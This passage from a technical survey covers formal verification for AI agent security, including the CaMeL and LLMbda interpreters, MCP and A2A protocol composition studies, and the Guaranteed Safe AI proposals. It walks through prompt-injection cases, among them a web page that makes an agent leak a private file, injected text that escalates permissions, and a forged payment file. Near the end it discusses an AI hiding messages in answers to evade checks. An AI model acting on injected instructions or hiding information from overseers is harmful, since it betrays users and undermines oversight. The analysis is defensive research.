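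In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the genuine payment request and the forged one come from the same untrusted file, so blocking the forged payment would block the genuine one too. CaMeL's original evaluation included a successful attack of the same kind, which Debenedetti and colleagues placed outside their threat model.

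### Verifying the interpreter

CaMeL's guarantee depends on an interpreter that nobody has verified, and Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how it tracks tags. One involves code that doesn't run, a problem researchers have known about since the 1970s. Suppose the variable *rich* starts as true, and the program sets it to false only in a branch that depends on a secret account balance. If the program skips that branch, CaMeL never marks *rich* as secret, although its value reveals something about the balance. The policy will then allow a later line to send an email that depends on *rich*.

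Another mistake is simpler and probably more dangerous. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. An outsider can't exploit either mistake at will, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the outsider's text. But the model may well write such code by accident, since inserting values into text is very common in Python.

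LLMbda's theorems rule out mistakes of this kind in its own interpreter. For example, LLMbda stops a program that tries to change its conversation with the model in a branch that depends on a secret, because in other runs the absence of that change would reveal information about the secret. The theorems describe the same Lean code that runs the agent, so LLMbda doesn't have Cedar's gap between a model and a separate implementation. The theorems also show that endorsing untrusted data can't leak a secret, although it can let an attacker influence an action.

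Users of LLMbda still have to trust Lean, the code that contacts the language model over the network, and the developers who label each data source and put checks in the tools. The theorems also assume that all data sources are part of the program, so the banking tools in the tests were simulations written in LLMbda. Garby and colleagues have not yet tested the other three AgentDojo environments. LLMbda also requires language models to write programs in a language they have never seen, whereas CaMeL lets them use Python.

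## Agent protocols used in combination

LLMbda's theorems assume that every data source belongs to one program. In practice, agents use tools that other companies run, and some pass work to other companies' agents. Two standards connect these parts: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AgentCore's gateway uses for tool calls, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which connects independent agents. Since August 2026 both have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

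### Hosts, clients, servers and users

An MCP system has a host, one or more clients and one or more servers. The host is the application the user works with, such as a chat program or a code editor. It connects to the language model and stores the conversation. A server offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or reading files. The host creates a separate client for each server. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. The host then adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from.

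Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that servers should be easy to build, so the host handles the complicated work. It also states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* describes three parties in A2A: a user, a client that acts for the user, and a server that gives access to a remote agent. The server's operator publishes an agent card, which lists the remote agent's skills, its address and how to log in. The client reads the card, sends a task and receives the result. One aim of A2A is to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. For instance, the shop's support agent could look up orders through an MCP server and use A2A to ask a courier company's agent about a lost parcel.

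Developers build clients and servers with software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code. In July 2026 the main MCP kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

### Which requirements bind

In technical standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

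An implementation conforms to a standard if it obeys every MUST. The standard guarantees a property only if every conforming implementation has it. A SHOULD can't guarantee a property, because an implementation can depart from it and still conform.

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. These are some of its security rules, from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

| Control | Level |
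|---|---|
| Servers check tool inputs and control access | MUST |
| Servers sanitise tool outputs | MUST |
| A person can refuse tool calls | SHOULD |
| Clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| Clients check results before the model receives them | SHOULD |
| Clients log tool use for audits | SHOULD |

A host can therefore run every tool call without asking anyone, keep no log, and still conform to the standard. Users of a particular product may approve every sensitive action, but the standard doesn't guarantee this.

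Before the July version, the Model Context Protocol project published an overview with stricter wording, under which hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives the key words their fixed meaning only in capitals. The overview also states that MCP itself can't enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

The July version also phases out a feature that carried servers' log messages to clients. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends OpenTelemetry, a general system for recording what software does, and documents how to attach a tracking number to requests. If the servers kept records, the tracking number would help an investigator match them across several servers.

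### How AgentThread searches for violations

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentThread, a method for finding out what such standards permit. The researchers applied it to five protocols: MCP; A2A; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which has built-in identity checks and encryption; the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP); and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

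AgentThread starts by extracting, with machine assistance, each clause in a protocol's text that affects behaviour or security. It records whom the clause applies to, its requirement level and where it appears. A validator rejects any record whose quoted passage isn't in the source. AgentThread extracted 37 clauses from MCP.

A compiler then turns the records into a state machine in TLA+, a language for describing a system by its starting states and its possible steps. The steps include those the protocol allows, accidents such as a login token expiring, and an adversary's actions, such as putting an instruction into a tool's output. If a clause has two readings, the state machine allows both.

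The researchers add invariants, conditions that should be true in every state the system can reach. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, write out several of them. For delegation, they require

delegated(*A*, *B*) ⊆ permissions(*A*),

which means that agent *A* can pass on to agent *B* only permissions that *A* originally had. For audits, the number of log entries must never be smaller than the number of messages.

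Next, the program TLC searches the reachable states for one that breaks an invariant. It checks each invariant separately because it stops at the first violation. The models are small. The one for MCP has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and runs have at most 12 operations. Any violation TLC finds occurs in a real run of the model, but finding none does not prove that the invariants hold in larger systems.

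Finally, AgentThread replays the violating run on real software. Hand-written adapters translate each step into a call to the SDK, and the test checks the invariant after every step. If no such calls exist, the researchers look in the source code for the missing control instead.

### Breaches, omissions and the researchers' own requirements

The researchers applied 11 checks to each of the five protocols. Of the 55 results, 35 were failures, 10 were passes, and 10 were not applicable. Every protocol failed the checks on user consent, audit records, credential handling, and safe behaviour after errors.

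These 35 failures are not all security bugs, because Zheng and colleagues distinguish them by what the standard requires.

| Basis of the check | Meaning of a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | breach of the standard | MCP's SDK does not sanitise tool outputs |
| SHOULD | missing recommendation | MCP systems may run without consent or logs |
| Nothing in the standard | missing control that the researchers think should exist | A2A sets no limits on what an agent delegates |

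They give no total for each class. They describe only one breach of a MUST requirement in detail, the missing sanitisation in MCP. Five malicious instructions passed through the SDK unchanged. The official example servers for web pages, databases and code repositories also passed on every injection pattern tried, 11 in all.

The example servers are better evidence of a breach than the SDK, since the rule applies to servers and an SDK could leave sanitising to whoever builds the server. The rule is also too vague to verify. "Sanitise" has a clear meaning for a database query, but nobody has an exact test for whether a paragraph of English contains an instruction that a language model will follow. A server that fetches an article about prompt injection should probably return the examples in it.

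The numbers overstate what the model checker adds when a standard omits a control. If a standard doesn't require logs, anyone can see from the text that a system can conform without keeping any. Zheng and colleagues answer that reading the text doesn't show whether a system can reach the bad state, and doesn't produce a run to replay. Their argument is stronger for violations that take several steps, such as a permission that grows as agents pass it along.

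Of the 80 implementation tests, 64 were on the individual protocols' SDKs, 7 on MCP's example servers and 9 on combinations. The paper's main table counts 12 of the 35 failures as confirmed in software, but its summary of the tests lists additional confirmed failures for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol, so 12 is probably too low.

Some of the MCP results need redoing, because the study used the November 2025 version. In one violating run, a session closes but its credential stays valid. The current version, from July, has no protocol-level sessions, so that run can't occur in the same form, although a credential can still stay valid after it is no longer needed. The findings on sanitisation, consent and logging still apply, because the requirement levels of those rules haven't changed.

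### Thirty failures between protocols

The researchers studied combinations by joining two models with a bridge, which represents the software that carries information from one protocol to the other. They checked 43 security conditions on the joint models, and 30 failed.

| Combination | Conditions checked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 |
| One MCP server behind another | 7 | 5 |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 |
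| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 |
| Two A2A systems | 4 | 2 |

In the combination of MCP and A2A, a tool returns text containing a hidden instruction, and the bridge between the protocols passes it to a program that coordinates several agents. One of those agents ends up with permissions nobody granted it. Neither protocol's log contains the whole sequence, because the bridge is outside both. The combinations with ANP failed even though ANP verifies identities, because a verified sender can still send unsafe content.

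Combining MCP with the Agent Client Protocol is especially risky because the Agent Client Protocol does not restrict where a coding agent can write files. Text from a web page could lead the agent to change a script that the developer's computer runs automatically.

Most of these failures have been found only in models. The nine tests on combinations cover two of the eight pairs, and four of those tests were only inspections of source code. The researchers had nothing to run for pairs without a bridge in production use. The proportion of 30 in 43 also depends on which conditions they chose, so it doesn't measure how many real deployments are vulnerable.

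*AgentRFC*, from March 2026, reached similar results, with 33 failures in specifications, 42 implementation tests, and violations of 20 out of 21 conditions on combinations. It is not independent confirmation, because both of its authors also worked on AgentThread and the two papers cover the same five protocols with 11 checks each. Both also report 37 clauses for MCP, so the June study probably reused at least part of the data.

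The papers disagree about ANP, which shows how much the results depend on how researchers read a protocol's documents. In March, Zheng and Zhang called ANP the least mature protocol and judged its message format, session rules and identity checks to be underspecified. In June, ANP passed all three checks, and Zheng and colleagues credited it with the strongest built-in mechanisms of the five protocols. ANP's documents may have improved between the studies, or the studies may have used different documents, since the March paper cites a white paper and calls the protocol the "Agent Negotiation Protocol".

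### Two correct servers and a leaked file

Zheng and colleagues' main example comes from the security company Snyk. A host uses one server that fetches web pages and another that reads files. The user asks for a summary of a web page. The page contains a hidden instruction to read a private file and then fetch a web address that includes the file's contents. Whoever runs the site at that address receives the contents.

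Both servers worked correctly. One fetched the addresses it was given, and the other returned the requested file. Their specifications cover how each answer must relate to its request, but not why the request was made. The missing rule is that text from a web page must not authorise reading a file or sending it out. Like noninterference, this rule is defined by comparing runs of the system, so a host can enforce it only by imposing a stricter rule.

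A model with three yes-or-no variables is enough to find a suitable rule. *Page* records whether text from the web is in the language model's context, *file* records whether a private file is in the context, and *leak* records whether that file has been sent out. All three start as "no".

| Step | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page | always | *page* becomes "yes" |
| Read a file | always | *file* becomes "yes" |
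| Send the file out | *page* and *file* are both "yes" | *leak* becomes "yes" |

The invariant is that *leak* stays "no". A model checker would find that the run "fetch, read, send" violates it. Having the host refuse to read files once *page* is "yes" would block that run, but the checker would then find "read, fetch, send". In that run, the file is already in the context when the page arrives, so an instruction in the page could lead the agent to send it without another read.

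The host must therefore also refuse to fetch pages once *file* is "yes". The two variables can then never both be "yes", so a leak is impossible. But the agent can no longer compare a private file with a web page in the same conversation. Defences inside one agent, such as CaMeL, track individual values to avoid some of this loss.

### What a composition theorem would assume

A composition theorem derives a property of a whole system from properties of its parts. Zheng and Zhang cite work by Cortier and Delaune showing that cryptographic protocols can be secure separately but insecure when used together.

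One common form of such a theorem gives each component a guarantee *G* that holds if its surroundings satisfy an assumption *A*. If each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees, and the argument is not circular, all the guarantees hold in the combined system. The file server in the example is safe only if every request reflects what the user wants. The fetch server doesn't guarantee that, the language model can't, and MCP has no MUST requirement that the host do so.

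The host's rule in the small model would fill this gap, but a proof that it works in a real system would need several assumptions:

- Every tool call goes through the host.
- The host knows which tools return untrusted text and which can send information out. Servers can attach descriptions of how their tools behave, but clients MUST treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted.
- The tools do only what the host thinks they do. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, describe an unofficial MCP server for email that worked normally for 15 versions before it began secretly copying messages to an outsider.
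- The model includes everything the components share. If the fetch server saves pages to the same disk that the file server reads, hostile text can return later as an ordinary file.
- Any other agent that receives part of the context applies the same rule.

AgentThread's models include a simple form of such assumptions. Each bridge has a contract that lists what the bridge may do, such as add text to the context, read files or use the network. Zheng and colleagues want future protocols to include explicit contracts of this kind and to make somebody responsible for enforcing them.

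### Whether the host can be responsible

MCP makes the host responsible for security policy, user consent and interactions between servers. This is sensible when one host has several servers, because only the host has access to the whole conversation.

The security company OX Security reported that MCP's SDKs start local servers by passing a command from the client's configuration to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can change the configuration can run any program. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied in April 2026 that MCP's trust model assumes a trustworthy configuration, so the host's developer is responsible for safeguards. The proposed fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published a description in a new format.

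To find out who enforces each security control, Zheng and colleagues compiled 35 records of controls in four of the protocols. They found 32 gaps, and in 18 of them the specification makes somebody responsible but the SDK provides no mechanism. Only ANP's identity check had both an owner and enforcement in the SDK. They found no owner for security across protocols.

For MCP this last conclusion is a little too strong, since the designers do make the host responsible for interactions between servers. But they don't specify what the host must prevent, so a host that passes everything from one server to another still conforms. The study also tested SDKs and example servers, not finished applications. If the host is supposed to supply the controls, one would expect an SDK to lack them. Refuting the designers' position would require testing popular hosts.

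There are still good reasons to doubt that security can be left to individual developers. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of one method MCP clients use to register with servers. Of the tested servers that used authorisation, 96.6% had a flaw in this method, and some of these flaws let attackers intercept login codes. The July version formally deprecates the method but keeps it available for compatibility.

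The argument for the host also fails when no host can observe the whole task. If one MCP server calls another, the host may be able to observe only the server it calls directly. With A2A, each company runs its own agent and keeps its internal state private, so the shop's host can't check what the courier's agent does with the shop's data. Both sides would need to accept a common rule, and a binding requirement in the standard would help most here.

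The July version also creates new duties for developers. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the language model an identifier to pass back later. The server should check that the caller may use it. But if a user has two baskets, an injected instruction could make the model pass the wrong basket's identifier, and the check would still succeed. SecurityWeek reports that the internet company Akamai similarly found that the new version removes several kinds of vulnerability but depends heavily on good implementation in other areas.

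### Adding security after adoption

Bucknall and colleagues compare agent protocols with earlier internet protocols, whose secure versions often took decades to spread. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. DNSSEC, which protects the directory of internet addresses against forgery, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%.

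The technology worked in both cases, but it was costly to deploy, and adopters often gained little while others stayed with the old system. HTTPS became widespread after a free service made certificates easy to obtain, browsers began warning about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures for MCP, such as free security scans, SDKs that warn about unverified servers, and certification requirements from large customers.

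There may be less time to secure MCP, which had over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. Bucknall and colleagues claim that the conditions for a security deficit are present in MCP, not that it already has one. Web developers in 2000 could install a working form of encryption, but Bucknall and colleagues note that many of the security problems of AI agents have no robust solutions yet.

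The July release is some evidence against their pessimism. It removed sessions and the opening exchange between client and server, which broke existing software, yet the four main SDKs supported it on the first day. But developers had asked for that change because it makes servers easier to run at scale. A rule that stops agents from combining web pages with private files would make products less useful, so I expect it would meet much more resistance.

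A small group could still add such a rule, because two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over MCP. Bucknall and colleagues criticise this concentration of power but acknowledge that it might help security. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, and regular releases stop accepting new features two and a half months before publication, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

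## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and proofs about the physical world

Permission checks and protocol rules restrict what programs send to each other, but much of the harm people fear from advanced AI would happen outside computers, for example if someone used it to make a biological virus or shut down a power grid. The most ambitious proposals for formal guarantees cover such events too.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call for hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a broader family of designs, which check an AI system's actions against a mathematical model of the world. The second paper's co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

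### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. They note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

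The next premise is that harm is an outcome. A proof about a neural network's outputs can't show that nobody will get hurt unless something connects the outputs to their effects. The design therefore has three components:

- The *world model* describes what could happen after a given action.
- The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the action meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

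If an AI system proposed new settings for a power grid, the verifier would check each proposal before it took effect. Nobody would need to understand the AI system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by rigour.

| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | assumptions hidden in the training data | cause-and-effect models that human experts have audited | no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
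| Specification | human judges' intuitions | hand-written rules for limited properties | everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | improvised tests | automated search for failures | a proved limit on the probability of failure, short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough world models must be possible. The worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and it could do so only if the world were predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI has to predict only what its chosen plan will do, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can read.

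### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A supplier sends a program together with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys certain rules. The recipient's computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. The early rules were modest, such as not mixing up types of data. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same check on GPUs, drones and DNA synthesisers, starting with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. Their argument has five steps:

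1. If a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
3. People therefore need technology whose safety has a proof.
4. Checking a proof is cheap whoever wrote it, so people can accept proofs from an AI they don't trust.
5. Hardware that refuses programs without proofs will keep unsafe programs from running.

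The first step relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If no proof of safety exists, then some structure that satisfies the axioms is unsafe. But that structure may not be the real machine, because the axioms may describe the machine too loosely. Even if a proof exists, it may be too long to find. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to check one at a time.

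In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro makes the more modest claim that a complex system without a safety proof is "very likely to be unsafe". This is plausible for software that faces capable attackers, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

The fourth step is the strongest. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for all of mainstream mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a correct checker will reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, however clever the AI that wrote it.

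They also expect most of the deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn them into code that is easier to verify. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that ordinary code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues' main design avoids this problem by keeping the network and checking its outputs.

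### Whether the model contains the world

Andrew Dickson is the best-known critic of these proposals. Ammann, a contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes Dickson's 2024 objections and answers them one by one. Dickson's first objection is that a proof covers only a simplified and uncertain model of the world. For instance, the Perseverance lander's software was guaranteed against certain internal faults, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars.

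Ammann replies that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it allows every outcome that is really possible. Let *M*(*a*) be the set of outcomes the model allows after action *a*, *W*(*a*) the set of outcomes that are really possible, and *S* the set of acceptable outcomes. The verifier proves that *M*(*a*) ⊆ *S*. If *W*(*a*) ⊆ *M*(*a*), then *W*(*a*) ⊆ *S*, and the action is safe.

This is the refinement argument with the world in place of the code. It has the same limits, so a property that compares runs, such as secrecy, may not carry over. But people can prove that a program refines a model only because a program has a mathematical meaning. They can't prove this about the world, so the evidence for *W*(*a*) ⊆ *M*(*a*) has to come from measurement and experiment.

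Dickson's second objection is that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely enough. Ammann's reply works well here. Suppose an AI controls a heater in a tank of water that must stay below 60 degrees. A thermometer shows that the water is between 18 and 22 degrees, and in the model the heater adds at most 3 degrees a minute. These bounds are enough to prove that the water will be at most 52 degrees after ten minutes, without knowing its exact starting temperature or the position of any molecule.

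A model this cautious may allow so much that the verifier can prove nothing useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. But if the set includes a driver who may swerve into the next lane at any moment, the verifier can hardly ever prove that a self-driving car can overtake safely. Leaving that driver out of the set means the proof doesn't cover a real danger. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

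Ammann's example of a successful simplified model is the simulation used to train a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The simulation imitates the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how far the springs differ from the rubber. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to win, but a guarantee needs a known limit on the error.

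### Runtime checks on the model

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest quantifying uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. This is one reason to approve an AI's actions for short periods and then check again.

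Dickson objects that such figures are estimates and not guarantees. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish a limit on a probability. That is correct for probabilities within the model, but engineers have to estimate ε from experience, and an AI may create situations that nobody has experienced. An AI that searches for the best plan according to the model may even tend to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

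The proposal therefore includes a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. If the faulty heater adds 6 degrees a minute to water that starts at 20, the thermometer shows 26 after the first minute. The model allows at most 25, so the monitor can turn the heater off long before the water reaches 60.

Turning a system off is not always safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in traffic. Their design has a trustworthy backup controller that can take over. In a version Ammann describes, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the system after the main controller's next steps, not that the main controller will always be safe. If the water in the tank can warm by another 5 degrees after the heater goes off, the main controller must hand over before the water reaches 55.

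Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but comments that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but less so to the design, in which the proof depends on an assumption and the monitor tests that assumption. The more serious limitation is that a monitor needs a sensor for the failure and enough time to respond, and there may be no backup controller for a virus that has already left the laboratory.

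### Whether the machine matches the proof

Dickson asks how anyone would know, even with a perfect model of a machine, that the real machine matches the one in the proof. The real one may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system using special security hardware, but accepts that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with that hardware.

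As with hardware attestation, the customer still has to trust the manufacturer. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that erase their keys when sensors detect someone trying to open them. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. Such a proof would need a model of the physical world, so Dickson's first objection would also apply to it.

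### Specifying harm

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool that about a million developers use, distinguishes four levels. A property is something that should always or never be true, such as "no customer gets back more than they paid". A specification, in his sense, describes what the system does, so it is closer to a formal model. The implementation is the code that carries out that behaviour. The fourth level is reality, which is what people care about. Each level can fail to match the next, as with the refund gate.

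In his view, a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers analysed the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down. Written assumptions have the advantage of being easier to criticise, but they are no more likely to be true. People also tend to forget them once there is a proof, as shown by the web pages that call seL4 "unhackable".

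DNA synthesis shows how hard the top level is. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that an AI for biochemical design would produce only what was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of the DNA in the human body does.

Omohundro later commented that they had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make only those. This is far more practical, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text. It also promises much less, because the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, and the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmful.

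Ammann tries to keep more of the original aim. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check that none of its proteins would let it into a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a whole body. Like most cautious tests, this one would wrongly reject some safe cases, including useful gene therapies. It also covers only infection, while Dalrymple and colleagues' example of DNA screening includes toxic chemicals.

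The record of aviation suggests that safety requirements deserve the most attention. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that Guaranteed Safe AI addresses three: the model of the environment, the safety requirements and verification. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, although the industry uses very little formal proof. Investigators traced the failures to requirements that missed some hazards. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

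This shows that careful engineers can build the specified system correctly and still have specified the wrong thing. It isn't evidence that other industries can do without proof, because aircraft software has not usually had to withstand an intelligent attacker.

### Collision avoidance with neural networks

ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near, is a good test of the dispute because aircraft motion is comparatively easy to model. The original rules filled a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units. A network uses the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed to recommend a weak or strong turn left or right, or to indicate that there is no conflict.

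Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of single networks. They proved, for instance, that one network always recommends a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They also found an input that violates another property, which requires that, when vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, a network either repeats that advice or reports no conflict.

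These properties concern one answer at a time, but a collision depends on many answers and on how the aircraft move between them. If a network alternated between recommending a left turn and a right turn every second, each turn might be a sensible way to avoid the intruder, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. Their world model made the task easy by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each recommendation at once, and the intruder flew in a straight line. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. When this failed to prove the system safe, they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks also let the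 aircraft collide.

The proofs from 2017 were correct, and networks of this kind could still guide an aircraft into a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues are therefore right that a guarantee about outcomes needs a model of more than the network. The result also shows that a model used to prove safety has to err towards allowing too much rather than too little. Bak and Tran's model leaves out most of what can go wrong in flight, yet the collisions they found are still a serious warning, since some real intruders do fly straight. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have meant little for real flights, because sensors make errors and intruders turn.

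### AI-written proofs and the Signal protocol

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving theorems, but doubted that it would soon help with modelling and specification, which he considered the harder part. AI has since made very fast progress at proving theorems.

In the project described in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote and proved about 5,100 theorems, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of verified code. At that rate, verifying a program the size of the seL4 kernel would cost tens of thousands of dollars, although a kernel may be harder to verify. The original seL4 proof took experts decades of combined work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks.

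In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had verified core parts of the Signal protocol, which protects messages in Signal and several other apps. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) state in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the proofs reach down to machine instructions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AlphaProof Code* that people worked with an AI agent to write the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and Lean's small core program accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

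The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, some 1.2 million lines are about the protocol and 5.3 million are about the individual machine instructions. The proved properties include authentication and the secrecy of the first key exchange. The agents also proved that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read older messages, and that a conversation can become private again after a temporary break-in.

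These are the first proofs to connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol. They apply to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. People still have to trust, among other things, about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a description of how the processor executes instructions. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but a person reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours to read it.

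The result is narrower than some coverage suggested, including that of Tom's Hardware, which called it a "complete formal proof" of the code behind Signal's encryption. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) specifies that the verified program was a small one built around Signal's library, for one-to-one sessions and messages, and not the whole library. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proofs assume that the basic cryptographic operations work correctly and do not certify the apps or users' phones. Even if the proofs are correct, an intruder who controls a phone can read the messages on its screen.

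One experiment tested the specifications as well as the agents. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. The specifications were therefore strong enough to rule out those two bugs, whereas IronFleet's specification had failed a similar test.

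The work took four weeks, but it did not start from scratch. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code helped, and that DeepMind did not disclose the project's cost. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Chaudhuri says there is still "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

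### Which objections cheaper proof answers

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which largely answers the objection that formal verification takes too much labour. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro said the two hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and they correctly predicted that AI would soon transform theorem proving. Verified software could make it much harder to steal an AI model or attack a power station. Hatfield-Dodds also favours such work, but argues that it is no substitute for making AI itself safe.

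An AI that proves theorems a thousand times faster would not resolve the objections about the physical world. Signal was a good candidate for proof because cryptographers had spent decades defining secrecy and authentication precisely, and because a processor comes with a detailed description of what each instruction does. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need equally good definitions of harm and a description of human biology. If the definitions or the description are wrong, a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion.

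Ammann expects AI to help build the world model too, by suggesting pieces of it, searching for contradictions and producing surprising examples for people to judge. But Ammann thinks AI should not write the model alone, because a mistaken or scheming system could introduce errors. People would still have to read and understand the result, so their time may become the main limit on how much anyone can verify.

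Researchers also disagree about how much useful work the method could cover. Ammann considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because language is too open a domain, but suitable for electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to narrow, well-understood tasks when they argue that the method is feasible, and to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is necessary.

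A capable AI might also hide a message or a harmful effect in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If eight answers were acceptable, the choice among them could carry three bits. Most valuable tasks, such as designing a machine or writing a program, have very many acceptable answers, so the strict rule would exclude them. Ammann would allow a looser rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

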